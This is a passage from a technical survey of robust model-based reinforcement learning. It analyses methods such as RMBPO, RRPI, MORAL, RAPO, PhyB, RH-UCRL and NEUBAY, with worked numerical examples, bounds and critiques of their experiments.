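Even with the noise, the altered robots stay outside the KL set. The noise enters through Hopper's three torques, so it can spread the next state in only a few directions, and a heavier torso usually moves the next state to a point that none of those torques could produce. The divergence is therefore still infinite, and only experiments can show whether RMBPO helps on a heavier robot.

### What pessimism can cost in the original environment

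Herremans and colleagues extend the MBPO bound to a policy trained in the auxiliary model. With G for the real return and Ĝ_aux for the return in the auxiliary model, the bound is

$$G(\pi) \ge \hat G_{\text{aux}}(\pi) - \frac{2\gamma\, r_{\max}(\varepsilon_m + 2\varepsilon_\pi + \varepsilon_{\text{aux}})}{(1-\gamma)^2} - \frac{4\,r_{\max}\,\varepsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}$$

The model error ε_m and policy shift ε_π have the same meaning as in Janner and colleagues' original, and both fractions again reduce the guaranteed return. The new quantity, ε_aux, is the total variation distance between the auxiliary and nominal models' predictions, averaged over the states the policy visits at each time step, then maximized over time steps. It adds to ε_m because the auxiliary model's distance from the real environment is at most its distance from the nominal model plus the nominal model's error. Both models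 are known networks, so a designer can estimate ε_aux directly, and the KL divergence limits it.

The extra term is again discouragingly large. Suppose the auxiliary model shifts each of Hopper's 12 predictions (11 for the state and one for the reward) by just 0.01 standard deviations. The total variation distance is then about 0.014. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, the extra term is about 270, although no return can exceed 100.

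The extra term, ε_aux, is also often unnecessary. If the auxiliary model is pessimistic about a policy, the policy's return in that model is no higher than in the nominal model. The original bound, which starts from the nominal return, then implies the new bound without ε_aux. The term matters only if the auxiliary model has accidentally become optimistic about the policy.

A simpler argument gives a more useful limit on how much return pessimism sacrifices in the nominal model. Suppose the best policy for the nominal model earns 100 there and 85 in the auxiliary model. If training has found the best policy for the auxiliary model, this robust policy must earn at least 85 in that model. If the auxiliary model is pessimistic about the robust policy, the policy also earns at least 85 in the nominal model. It therefore loses at most 15 there, which is the amount by which the auxiliary model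 lowers the return of the best nominal policy. A designer could estimate this amount by training an ordinary MBPO policy and running it in both models. The estimate would not account for the nominal model's errors or measure returns in an altered environment.

### Experiments with RMBPO

Herremans and colleagues (2024) tested RMBPO after 15,000 real steps on InvertedPendulum, 125,000 on Hopper and 230,000 on Walker2d. They then changed the robot's mass, the friction or the amount of action noise. They took the mass and friction tests from the RARL experiments to avoid accusations of picking conditions that suited their method.

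RMBPO's returns held up better than MBPO's in the altered simulators, and its robustness often fell between that of non-robust methods and RARL. This ordering fits the results of Zouitine and colleagues, who report that robust methods trained only in the nominal environment, which cannot learn from altered transitions, perform worse than those that can sample from the whole uncertainty set. RMBPO trains only in the nominal environment, whereas RARL trains with real disturbances in the simulator.

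Each result is an average over three training runs with different random seeds, which is too few for the 95% confidence bands in the plots. Herremans and colleagues calculated the bands by resampling the three results, which can never produce an average outside their range. If runs vary symmetrically around the true average, all three fall on the same side of it a quarter of the time, so even the widest possible band, from the lowest run to the highest, contains the true average only 75% of the time. They used the same three seeds in every experiment, which prevents selective reporting but does not reduce this uncertainty.

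The adversary also has to learn slowly. Herremans and colleagues set its learning rate to a tenth of the nominal model's, which considerably reduced the variation in returns during training. A slow adversary lags behind the worst case for the current policy, so it is probably somewhat less pessimistic.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning in a Sample-Efficient Setting*, the longer version of the work, is listed as a 2025 journal article in the University of Antwerp's *Publications Siemen Herremans*. It was presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026. It adds tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and compares RMBPO with other robust methods. Its tests of two simultaneous changes are harder than tests of one change because a policy may work under each change alone but not under both. For example, a heavier Hopper has to push off harder, which makes it more likely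 to slip on a slick floor.

Herremans and colleagues report that, in these tests, RMBPO matched or outperformed the other robust methods across a range of locomotion tasks and always needed less data. This result is stronger than the 2024 one and suggests that training only in the nominal environment hurts less than Zouitine and colleagues imply. The lower data use is weaker evidence for the auxiliary model itself, since MBPO already needs far fewer real steps than model-free algorithms. Only the comparison with plain MBPO isolates the auxiliary model's effect.

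For that comparison, Herremans and colleagues plot the share of test episodes that end below each level of return. RMBPO has fewer low-return episodes than MBPO. Average returns can obscure this kind of difference. For example, if one policy earns 3,000 in 90% of episodes and 300 in the rest, and another always earns 2,700, the first has the higher average, 2,730, even though it fails in one episode in ten. In some tasks, the reduction in failures came with a lower return in the unaltered environment. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely the altered conditions are.

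Subtracting the nominal network's prediction from the pessimistic network's shows what the adversary has changed. On Hopper, the largest differences were faster rotation of the torso, slower movement of the joints and a lower forward speed. These changes make the robot more likely to fall. They also loosely resemble the behavior of a top-heavy robot with weak motors, which may be why training against them helps when the torso gets heavier. But, as with any rectangular set, no single physical robot has to fit all the changes.

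### Robustness added after training

RMBPO's designer has to choose η before training, and changing it means training again. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, leave training alone and introduce the adversary only when the agent has to act. They train an ordinary MBPO agent and freeze its policy, critic and dynamics model. At every real step, a planner then looks for a better action than the policy's own:

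1. Sample many sequences of actions, starting from those that the trained policy proposes.
2. Imagine the outcome of each sequence in the dynamics model. After every prediction, move the next state a short distance in the direction that lowers the critic's value.
3. End a rollout early if the members of the ensemble disagree by more than a threshold h.
4. Score each sequence by its imagined rewards plus the critic's value for the final state, and shift the sampling towards sequences with high scores. Repeat this search seven times.
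5. Carry out the first action, observe the real next state, and plan again.

The perturbation in step 2 comes from projected gradient descent. If δ is the displacement of the predicted state s̄′, each update is

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{Proj}\Big(\delta - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla V(\bar s'+\delta)}{\|\nabla V(\bar s'+\delta)\|}\Big)$$

where α is the step size. The projection, Proj, shortens δ if it exceeds the allowed length. One to three updates were always enough to settle on a local minimum.

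The planner limits its adversary by distance in state space, as in the Wasserstein sets described earlier, rather than by KL divergence. The adversary can therefore reach states that have zero probability under the nominal model.

The perturbations prepare the agent for a changed environment, and the cut-off in step 3 guards against errors in the learned model. In an experiment on Reacher, a simulated robot arm, planning with the cut-off made the agent more robust than the original policy. Without the cut-off, the agent did worse than the original policy. Perturbing the states and changing the actions both take rollouts away from the training data, where the planner can exploit the model's errors. Making a method robust to environment change can therefore make model exploitation worse.

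The adversary also works with the wrong value function in one respect. Ideally it would move towards states with a low value under worst-case dynamics, but the frozen critic only estimates values for the unaltered environment. Suppose the adversary can reach two states:

| State | Value in the unaltered environment | Value under worst-case dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Slow but stable | 8 | 7 |
| Fast but close to falling | 9 | 2 |

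The critic's estimates lead the pessimistic model to the slow state, although the fast one is far more dangerous. The procedure is one exact update of the robust recursion applied to the critic's values when the rollout is a single imagined step, but there is no guarantee for longer rollouts. Herremans and colleagues argue that the two kinds of value often agree on which states are worst. For instance, a fallen Hopper has a value of 0 under any dynamics because the episode is over.

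The tests varied damping and gear ratio on Reacher, and torso mass and friction on Hopper. Each result is an average over five trained agents, with 20 episodes per agent. Planning reduced the loss of return in every case, including tests that changed two constants at once. In a control experiment, the same planner ran with the cut-off but without the perturbations. This ordinary planning gave little or no protection on Hopper, so the gain there comes from the adversary, but it accounted for a significant part of the improvement on Reacher. All comparisons are with MBPO and versions of the planner, so they do not show whether planning at decision time protects as well as training with RMBPO.

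Longer rollouts made Hopper more robust, but beyond about 70 steps the model's errors compounded and its predictions became unreliable. Herremans and colleagues chose 40 steps for Hopper and five for Reacher. On Hopper, the planner therefore depends on the model for much longer stretches than the policy did in training. Hopper did about equally well with the maximum perturbation size set from 0.045 to 0.075, and worse at 0.12.

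They chose these settings by hand, raising the perturbation size until performance in the unaltered environment collapsed, lowering the threshold h to restore it, and repeating the process until robustness stopped improving. Measuring robustness this way requires returns from altered simulators. An engineer who doesn't know how the environment will change could not follow the procedure exactly, so the published gains may be somewhat optimistic for that case.

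Planning also takes time at every step:

| GPU | Hopper, 20-step rollouts | Reacher, 5-step rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 0.09 s | 0.015 s |
| RTX 2080 Ti | 0.12 s | 0.024 s |
| A6000 | 0.15 s | 0.019 s |
| H200 | 0.09 s | 0.014 s |

The simulated Reacher acts every 0.02 seconds, so three of the four GPUs are fast enough to control it in real time. Hopper acts every 0.008 seconds, and even the fastest GPUs take about 11 times that long. These timings use 20-step rollouts, half the length listed for the Hopper experiments. If the time grows in proportion to rollout length, planning would be more than 20 times too slow for a physical robot with Hopper's control rate.

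## Choosing the worst model from an ensemble or a confidence set

RAMBO, ROMI, ROMBRL and RMBPO all use gradient descent to make a network's predictions more pessimistic, and that training causes many of their problems. A simpler design fits several models to the same data, leaves them unchanged, and lets an adversary choose which one makes each prediction. The adversary can only choose among the models' predictions, so the more the models disagree, the more it can change the outcome.

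### A second player that picks the model

Foffano, He and Oliehoek (2022) call this design REAL in *Robust Ensemble Adversarial Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Its three networks learn online from the agent's experience. At each imagined step, a second policy, the adversary, takes the state and the agent's action and selects the network that predicts the next state. Its reward is the negative of the agent's, so it learns which network most lowers the agent's whole future return. The adversary can be greedy, always choosing the network it has learned is worst for the agent, or epsilon-random, choosing a network at random with probability ε and the worst one otherwise.

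Foffano (2022), in *REAL Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis, examines what the networks learned on Frozen Lake, a four-by-four grid of ice with holes. In one state, the action "down" usually moves the agent closer to the goal but sometimes drops it into a hole. After 900 real steps, the networks predicted:

| Outcome | True probability | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
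| Moves closer to the goal | 0.6 | 0.009 | 0.000 | 0.069 |
| Falls into a hole | 0.2 | 0.977 | 0.967 | 0.910 |

The adversary selected model 2, the only one that gave the agent no chance of moving closer to the goal. But the true probability of falling is far below all three predictions. The networks had all made nearly the same error, so no choice among them could correct it. This error was pessimistic, but if all three had failed to predict the hole, the adversary could not have made the agent avoid it.

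On Frozen Lake, agents facing adversaries with ε of 0, 0.3 or 0.6 learned faster than a baseline without an adversary, while the agent facing the ε = 0.9 adversary behaved more like the baseline. On Pendulum, the greedy adversary helped slightly at first but made no difference by the end. The gain was largest on Cartpole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart, where the agent trained against the greedy adversary far outperformed the baseline.

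The Cartpole baseline, however, not only lacks an adversary but also averages the three predicted states. If one network predicts a pole leaning 10° left and another predicts 10° right, their average is an upright pole, which neither predicts. The agent with ε = 0.9, whose adversary picks at random nine times out of ten, ended at about the same return as the one with the greedy adversary. Much of the gain may therefore come from not averaging. Foffano attributes the improvement entirely to the adversary, but properly testing that would have required a run with ε = 1, where every pick is random.

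### More models, more pessimism

In the earlier example of model exploitation, an agent chose among ten actions that were all worth 0, using estimates with independent errors of standard deviation 1. Now suppose that N models estimate every action and the agent uses the lowest estimate for each. The third column gives the median estimate for the action the agent picks:

| Models | Average lowest estimate for one action | Estimate for the chosen action | Chance that all models overestimate an action, independent errors | The same chance if models share half of the error variance |
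|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | −0.85 | 0.24 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 10 | −1.54 | −0.72 | 0.1% | 9% |
| 100 | −2.51 | −1.93 | almost 0 | 1% |

With three models, the pessimism from taking the minimum nearly cancels the optimism from choosing the best action, but with ten, the pessimism is larger than the optimism. Adding models therefore increases pessimism, even if the designer adds them only to improve accuracy.

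The last two columns show how much the protection depends on the models' errors being independent. The chance that every model overestimates an action is 1/2ᴺ if their errors are independent but 1/(N + 1) if they share half of the error variance. If the models share all of their error, they give the same estimate, and the first row applies for any N. Networks trained on one dataset probably share much of their error where that dataset has gaps, which is where protection against model error matters most in offline learning.

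### The worst member in the critic's target

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty*, do without a second policy. Their offline method, RRPI, computes the critic's target under every ensemble member and uses the lowest:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r(s,a) + \gamma \min_i\ \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_i}\Big[\alpha \ln \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\, e^{Q(s',a')/\alpha}\Big]$$

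This is the robust recursion for a rectangular set, with the ensemble members P_i as the possible dynamics. The expression in brackets is a soft maximum over the next actions. It favours high-value actions but penalises departures from the previous policy, π_old. A larger α strengthens the penalty.

If each round finds the exact optimum, the worst-case return over the set never falls. The new policy maximises worst-case return minus the penalty, and the old policy incurs no penalty, so the new policy's penalised score is at least the old policy's worst-case return. The new policy's worst-case return is at least as high as that score. This guarantee applies only to the worst case over the ensemble, so it does not cover errors that all members share.

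RRPI had an average score of 89.1 over 18 D4RL datasets, including expert datasets and full training records. PMDB, an earlier ensemble method that targets a low quantile of the models instead of the minimum, averaged 88.2. The whole difference comes from one dataset, Walker2d's medium-replay data, so the two methods are about equally good on this benchmark.

RRPI's ablation is better evidence for an adversary than RAMBO's because it keeps the ensemble but selects a random member instead of the worst one. Scores fell on all 18 datasets, by 1.2% to 71.9%, with a median of about 10%, and varied more between runs. Applying these percentages to the original scores gives an average of about 78 without worst-case selection, a loss of 11 points. The paper partly attributes the loss to brittleness under harder dynamics, but D4RL scores measure only protection against model error.

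### The second-lowest of ten candidates

Always choosing the lowest-value prediction may be too pessimistic when the ensemble is large. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Cao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) trains 100 models but draws only ten candidate next states at each imagined step. Its method, MORAL, continues from the candidate with the second-lowest value. Rollouts have no fixed length and restart from recorded data when they reach a terminal state. MORAL also subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward.

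Cao and colleagues varied the number of candidates on the three expert datasets. The second column gives the average position of the second-lowest candidate, in standard deviations from the mean, if the candidates' values follow a normal distribution:

| Candidates | Position of the second-lowest | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.50 | 103.1 | 98.2 | 110.3 |
| 10 | −1.00 | 113.2 | 102.9 | 118.6 |
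| 15 | −1.25 | 102.3 | 95.0 | 103.2 |

Both more and less pessimism lowered the scores. With ten candidates, taking the lowest (at about −1.54) also did worse than taking the second-lowest. These tests required the real simulator, but Cao and colleagues then used the same setting for every dataset, which is much less tuning than RAMBO received.

MORAL averaged 86.3 over 15 datasets, compared with 83.5 for PMDB. In an ablation on 12 datasets, the full method averaged 80.0, compared with 72.7 without the uncertainty penalty and 32.7 without the adversary. The adversary's apparent contribution is over four times as large as in RRPI, possibly because MORAL's long rollouts give model errors more time to compound. Cao and colleagues do not specify how the version without an adversary selects transitions, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

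MORAL's candidates are sampled outcomes, so their spread includes random noise as well as disagreement between models. Even if every model were perfect, the second-lowest of ten draws would be about one standard deviation below average. This matters little in a nearly deterministic simulator like MuJoCo, but in a noisy environment MORAL would still be pessimistic about transitions that the models had learned exactly.

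### A set of simulators instead of learned models

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, apply a similar idea to changes in the environment. The "ensemble" in their method, RAPO, consists of physics simulators with different masses, friction levels and other constants, not learned models. It can therefore include a heavier robot, which an ensemble trained on one robot's data would not be expected to include, but the designer has to know in advance which constants might change.

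RAPO applies the KL reweighting described earlier to the whole set of simulators instead of always using the worst one. It multiplies each simulator's probability by e^(−βh), where h is the policy's average value in that simulator, and renormalizes. Suppose three equally likely simulators give values of 100, 90 and 60. With β = 0.05, their probabilities become about 10%, 16% and 74%, and the average value falls from 83 to 69, compared with 60 if only the worst simulator were used. A second network controls a similar reweighting of the possible next states at each step.

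Kim and Sreenath object to taking a strict minimum over samples because it is incompatible with a small limit on the KL divergence. Putting all the probability on one of m equally likely samples gives a divergence of ln m, which is about 2.3 for ten samples.

RAPO was tested on Walker2d with mass, inertia, friction and motor torque scaled from 0.5 to 1.5 times their normal values. It performed about as well as an ordinary policy near the normal values, and its performance declined much less than the ordinary policy's at values further from normal. Removing either kind of reweighting reduced robustness, and removing both reduced it most.

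In a second test, a simulated quadrotor moved a load hanging from a cable along a set path. The altered task used a heavier load and a longer cable than training, with stronger disturbances:

| Method | Error, training conditions | Error, altered conditions | Crashes, altered conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy (PPO) | 7.5 cm | 18.2 cm | 40% |
| Training on random simulators | 7.8 cm | 14.6 cm | 12% |
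| RARL | 8.4 cm | 15.2 cm | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 cm | 9.4 cm | 0% |

The errors exclude episodes that ended in a crash, so they probably understate RAPO's advantage. The number of episodes is unclear because the paper gives 20, which cannot produce a crash rate of 12%.

### Optimism for the agent, pessimism for the adversary

An agent that always plans for the worst model may never collect the data that would prove this model wrong. Suppose slow hopping has a known worst-case return of 50. Under the learned model, the worst-case return of fast hopping could be anywhere from 20 to 90, and its true value is 80. A pessimistic agent assumes 20 and always hops slowly, whereas an optimistic agent assumes 90, tries fast hopping and discovers that it is better.

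An adversary that represents changes in the environment has the same problem in reverse. Suppose that pushing Hopper forwards is known to reduce its return to 70. Nobody has tested backward pushes, but the model predicts they would give a return between 40 and 110, with a best guess of 75. An adversary that uses the best guess keeps pushing forwards. If backward pushes actually reduce the return to 45, the agent never trains against its main weakness. A pessimistic adversary uses the lowest predicted return, 40, which is below 70, so it pushes backwards and exposes the weakness.

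Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into an online algorithm called RH-UCRL. It learns how the next state depends on the state s, the agent's action a and the adversary's action b. The model supplies a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each prediction, and every function of this form counts as plausible:

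$$\tilde f(s,a,b) = \mu(s,a,b) + \beta\, u(s,a,b)\, \sigma(s,a,b), \qquad -1 \le u \le 1$$

Here u can differ for each predicted number, and β sets the width of the confidence region. For an agent's policy π and an adversary's policy ν, let J⁺(π, ν) be the highest return over these functions and J⁻(π, ν) the lowest. Each episode has three steps:

1. Choose the agent's policy π_t that maximises the minimum of J⁺(π, ν) over ν.
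2. Choose the adversary's policy ν_t that minimises J⁻(π_t, ν).
3. Run both policies in the real system and refit the model.

After the last episode, the algorithm returns the policy π_t with the highest J⁻(π_t, ν_t). The method handles environment change through the adversary and model error through the confidence region.

### The regret bound

Write R(π) for the real return of π against its worst adversary, and π\* for the policy with the highest R. If the true dynamics are in the confidence region, two chains of inequalities hold:

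$$R(\pi^*) \le \min_\nu J^+(\pi^*,\nu) \le \min_\nu J^+(\pi_t,\nu) \le J^+(\pi_t,\nu_t)$$

$$R(\pi_t) \ge \min_\nu J^-(\pi_t,\nu) = J^-(\pi_t,\nu_t)$$

The first chain requires an optimistic agent, and the second requires a pessimistic adversary. Subtracting them shows that the loss R(π\*) − R(π_t) is at most J⁺(π_t, ν_t) − J⁻(π_t, ν_t), which is the model's uncertainty about the two policies to be run next. If the loss is large, the uncertainty is also large, and running those policies yields data that reduce the uncertainty.

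Adding up the losses over T episodes of H steps gives the robust regret, which grows no faster than

$$L_r\, C^H \beta_T^H\, H^{3/2} \sqrt{T\,\Gamma_T}\,, \qquad C = (1 + L_f + 2L_\sigma)\sqrt{1 + L_\pi^2 + L_\nu^2}$$

Each L limits how fast a function can change: L_r for the reward, L_f for the dynamics, L_σ for the model's uncertainty, and L_π and L_ν for the two policies. Γ_T measures how much total uncertainty the model could still have during learning. The average loss per episode shrinks to zero if β_T^H √Γ_T grows more slowly than √T, as it does for some common Gaussian process models when H is fixed.

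The factor C^H makes the bound useless for long tasks. Even if L_f were 1 and the other constants in C were 0, C would be 2, and for H = 100 the factor would be about 10³⁰.

The theorem also assumes that the reward function is known, that the algorithm solves both optimisation problems exactly, and that the confidence region contains the true dynamics for every state and action at once. For the MuJoCo tasks, Curi and colleagues use an ensemble of five networks with β = 1, which gives a region of one standard deviation around the mean prediction. If each output had an independent Gaussian error, this region would contain all 11 numbers of Hopper's next state only 1.5% of the time. They rescale the uncertainty using held-out data, but where there are no data, all five networks can still make the same error and the region can miss the true dynamics.

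### What happens without either kind of exploration

Curi and colleagues trained RH-UCRL for 200 episodes on six MuJoCo tasks, with an adversary that pushed the robots. They then froze each agent's policy and trained a new adversary against it. RH-UCRL had the best worst-case returns overall. Two other versions were less robust, one with an optimistic agent whose adversary used the model's expected predictions, and one in which neither player explored. On InvertedPendulum, the first of these learned to balance the pole during training but failed against the new adversary.

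When the adversary could change the robot's mass, that version failed in much the same way as in the backward-push example. On InvertedPendulum, its adversary quickly settled on a small mass and never tried another, so the agent performed poorly at other masses. The differences were smaller when the agent and the adversary jointly controlled the same motors. Curi and colleagues suggest that in that case the agent's exploration supplies enough data for both.

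RH-UCRL also beat RARL, which was given 1,000 episodes. But RH-UCRL and RARL both need an adversary that acts in the real system during training, while RMBPO does not.

### The worst case, a quantile or an average

Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, argue that relying on a single model, whether the worst or a low quantile, wastes what the others have learned. Their offline method, PhyB, treats the dynamics as uncertain in the Bayesian sense. It draws ten models from a larger pool, keeps the five with the lowest expected next-state values q_i, and averages those values with weights

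$$w_i \propto e^{-q_i/\lambda}$$

A small λ brings the result close to the minimum, and a large one brings it close to a plain average of the five. Suppose nine models predict a next state worth 80, and one predicts a fall worth 20:

| Rule | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Lowest | 20 |
| Second-lowest | 80 |
| Plain average of all ten | 74 |
| PhyB, λ = 50 | 53 |
| PhyB, λ = 0.33 | 20 |

Suppose that in an ensemble of ten models, the lowest value predicted for an action is 20, from the tenth model, and the second-lowest is 80. If the tenth model is badly trained, 80 is right, and using the minimum makes the agent avoid a good action. If it is the only model that predicts a real danger, 20 is right, and using the second-lowest value hides that danger.

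PhyB's standard setting is λ = 0.33. Unless the values have been rescaled, a model whose value is 1 above the lowest gets only 5% of the weight given to the lowest-valued model. PhyB therefore averages the models' values where they nearly agree and in effect takes the minimum where they disagree strongly, so it offers little protection against one badly trained model.

Softening the minimum also weakens the guarantee. If the true dynamics are in the ensemble, the worst-case return never exceeds the real return. PhyB's bound allows its estimate to be too high by up to λγ ln k/(1 − γ), where k is the number of models it keeps. At γ = 0.99, this is about 53 points of return. The proof that its value updates converge requires λ to exceed 49.5 times the largest disagreement between models. With λ = 0.33, no two models could differ by more than 0.007 in value, which is unrealistic on these tasks.

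PhyB's experiments nevertheless suggest when less pessimism helps. On medium-expert data, scores were highest when PhyB discarded no models:

| Models drawn | Models kept | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 119.9 | 118.0 | 113.9 |
| 10 | 8 | 119.4 | 115.0 | 111.2 |
| 10 | 5 (standard) | 116.5 | 112.4 | 109.4 |
| 10 | 4 | 112.8 | 110.6 | 95.5 |
| 12 | 5 | 112.6 | 108.2 | 106.4 |

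On all three expert datasets, raising λ to 1 improved the score and lowering λ to 0.2 reduced it. Lin, Wang and Zheng also conclude that more pessimism is needed when the data are poor, but the evidence for this is weak. On the random datasets, λ = 0.2 raised the score for HalfCheetah by 3%, lowered it for Walker2d by 5% and barely changed it for Hopper.

PhyB averaged 91.0 and RRPI's strict minimum averaged 89.1 on the same 18 datasets. The entire difference comes from two HalfCheetah datasets, expert and full-replay. On a currency-trading task with random prices, PhyB scored 101.6, slightly above RAMBO's 99.6.

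A strict minimum over a few well-trained models is the better choice when a failure would be serious and the data are sparse, because a low estimate from any one model is enough to lower the result. A weighted average or a low quantile is better when the data already contain good behaviour, or when the ensemble is so large that its minimum mostly reflects the least accurate member. As models are added, a fixed quantile, such as the lowest 20%, keeps the level of pessimism steadier than a fixed rank does.

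## Comparison with other defences against model error

An adversarial model changes what happens next in the imagined environment. Most other defences keep the nominal model's predictions and change the critic's estimates, the length of the rollouts or the reward for uncertain steps. A few change how the model learns, without making it pessimistic.

### Penalties for uncertainty

MOPO, an offline method from 2020, lowers the reward of every imagined step by an amount that grows with the model's uncertainty. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, apply the same rule to a walking robot:

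$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here u is the disagreement between the ensemble members' predictions of the next state, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy still trains on the nominal model's predictions, but it receives less reward for steps on which the ensemble's predictions disagree.

This penalty depends on how much the networks disagree, whereas a worst-case model responds to what the disagreement could cost. Suppose four networks predict the results of two of Hopper's actions, and λ is 10:

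| Action | Disagreement about the next state | Value of the next state in each network | Penalty | Loss if the worst network is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast hop | 0.5 | 79, 80, 80, 81 | 5 | 1 |
| Steep lean | 0.05 | 80, 80, 80, 0 | 0.5 | 60 |

The last column compares the worst value with the average of the four. The penalty discourages the fast hop, which is harmless, but has little effect on the steep lean, which may end in a fall. Raising λ to 1,200 would penalize the steep lean by the full 60 points, but it would also penalize the fast hop by 600.

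A large enough penalty weight λ makes the penalised value a lower bound on the true value. If the real next state always lies within u of the predicted one, and value changes by at most L per unit of distance, λ = γL is enough. But L has to hold for the most sensitive states, such as those just before a fall, so this λ penalises other states far too heavily.

Other methods measure uncertainty differently or respond to it differently. MOBILE uses disagreement about the value of the next state, so it would penalise the steep lean more than the fast hop. MOReL ends the rollout with a penalty once disagreement passes a threshold. Count-MORL bases its penalty on how often a state-action pair appears in the dataset. Estimation error shrinks with the square root of that count, so at this rate a pair recorded 100 times would get a tenth of the penalty of a pair recorded once. Hopper's continuous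 states never repeat exactly, so a count-based method also needs a rule for grouping similar ones.

COMBO lowers the critic's values for states and actions outside the dataset and leaves the reward unchanged. Bhamidipaty and colleagues note that it does this without explicitly estimating uncertainty. It therefore cannot directly distinguish unfamiliar actions whose outcomes the model predicts well from those whose outcomes it predicts badly.

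All of these methods can leave the dynamics model unchanged while the policy trains, which prevents the feedback between model and critic that makes RAMBO's values diverge. However, all except COMBO depend on accurate uncertainty estimates. Qiao and colleagues prefer adversarial training partly because it does not need these estimates, which they consider unreliable for neural networks.

### Penalties on a walking robot

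Li and colleagues tested their method, now known as RWM-U, on ANYmal D, a physical four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. The learned model takes the last 32 time steps as input, and five output networks on a shared base predict the next state. For each update, the policy is trained on 4,096 robots simulated by the learned model for 100 steps, or two seconds of motion.

A penalty weight λ of 1 worked. With λ at 0.5 or below, the policy earned high rewards in the model, but outside it the robot collided with things or failed to walk. With λ at 2 or above, the robot stood still or barely moved. Li and colleagues then trained a policy entirely on data from a real ANYmal D, without a physics simulator, and published a video of it running on the robot. The video shows that the approach can work on hardware, but not how often the robot falls or whether a policy trained without the penalty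 would have failed.

A later audit, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026), tested the released model's uncertainty estimate on 200 seconds of recorded simulated walking. Disagreement between the model's five networks correlated strongly with the size of its prediction errors, with a rank correlation of 0.90 after 100 steps. But the estimate badly understated how large the errors were. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate.

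A larger λ could correct a constant understatement, but this one grew along the rollout. To cover 68% of outcomes, the disagreement would need to be multiplied by 6.6 at the first step and by 31 at the hundredth, so a weight that suits the first step is almost five times too small by the hundredth. Singh attributes part of the understatement to two causes: the five networks share 89% of their parameters, and the released code feeds their average prediction back to all of them, which stops their rollouts from drifting apart. When each network continued from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose to 33%.

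Singh also trained policies inside several versions of the model and tested them in a separate, hand-built physics simulation. In a pilot, a policy from the released model fell in 10% of episodes. Policies from three single-network rebuilds fell in every episode, even though their imagined returns were higher (3.79 to 5.13, against 2.07 for the released model's policy). The recordings used to train the rebuilds contain no falls, and the rebuilds predicted a fall in at most 0.2% of imagined episodes. Adding five networks and the penalty did not fix the rebuilds, as one of the resulting policies stood still and the other fell every time.

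The penalty can make falling more rewarding than staying upright. Suppose Hopper earns 1 per step while upright but receives an uncertainty penalty of 1.5. At γ = 0.99, staying upright forever has a return of −50, while falling at once has a return of 0. Something similar happened in one of Singh's simulators, which was trained on six million transitions. Over 2,000 policy updates, the policy learned to end imagined episodes early, and their length fell from 228 steps to one. Singh attributes part of this failure to badly scaled training data and too little training of the model. A worst-case dynamics model cannot create the same incentive if rewards are known and never negative, since no return can then be below 0. This guarantee does not apply to RAMBO, because its adversary also alters the predicted reward.

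### Long rollouts in place of pessimism

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* questions whether offline methods need strong pessimism. Its first example is a choice between two slot machines. In the data, machine A pays out half the time and machine B is never played. A sufficiently pessimistic agent always plays A. An agent that can remember results could try B ten times and then stick with the better machine. Over 100 plays, if ten trials are enough to identify the better machine, this agent wins about 90 times when B pays out 90% of the time and about 46 times when B pays out 10% of the time. The pessimistic agent wins about 50 times in both cases.

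The paper's method, NEUBAY, therefore maximises the average return over plausible models instead of the lowest. It works as follows:

1. Train 100 networks on the dataset.
2. Start each rollout from a recorded history and use one randomly chosen network throughout, so that the agent faces a single consistent environment.
3. Continue until the episode ends or the networks disagree more than they do on any recorded transition.
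4. Train a policy and critic with memory, so that the agent can adapt to the environment it finds itself in.

NEUBAY uses uncertainty only to decide when to stop a rollout. It does not subtract an uncertainty penalty from the reward, and the critic estimates the value of the steps that would have followed. Layer normalisation rescales the networks' internal features at every step, which limits how far one prediction can move the state. On HalfCheetah, rollouts without layer normalisation diverged after about ten steps. With it, the longest rollouts ran for 256 to 1,000 steps on most tasks.

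NEUBAY averaged 80.1 on the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, close to the best pessimistic method's 83.6. It was further behind on NeoRL (64.7 against 73.3), though still well above ROMI's average of about 52, and on AntMaze (28.8 against 64.9). It scored highest on seven of 33 datasets, and three of those gains were statistically significant.

The paper also added a reward penalty to NEUBAY and changed nothing else, which is a cleaner test of pessimism than a comparison between methods:

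| Penalty weight | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL locomotion | AntMaze, four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 12.0 |

Strong penalties clearly hurt performance, and mild ones made no difference on D4RL. The test somewhat favours the version without a penalty, because the other settings had been tuned for that version.

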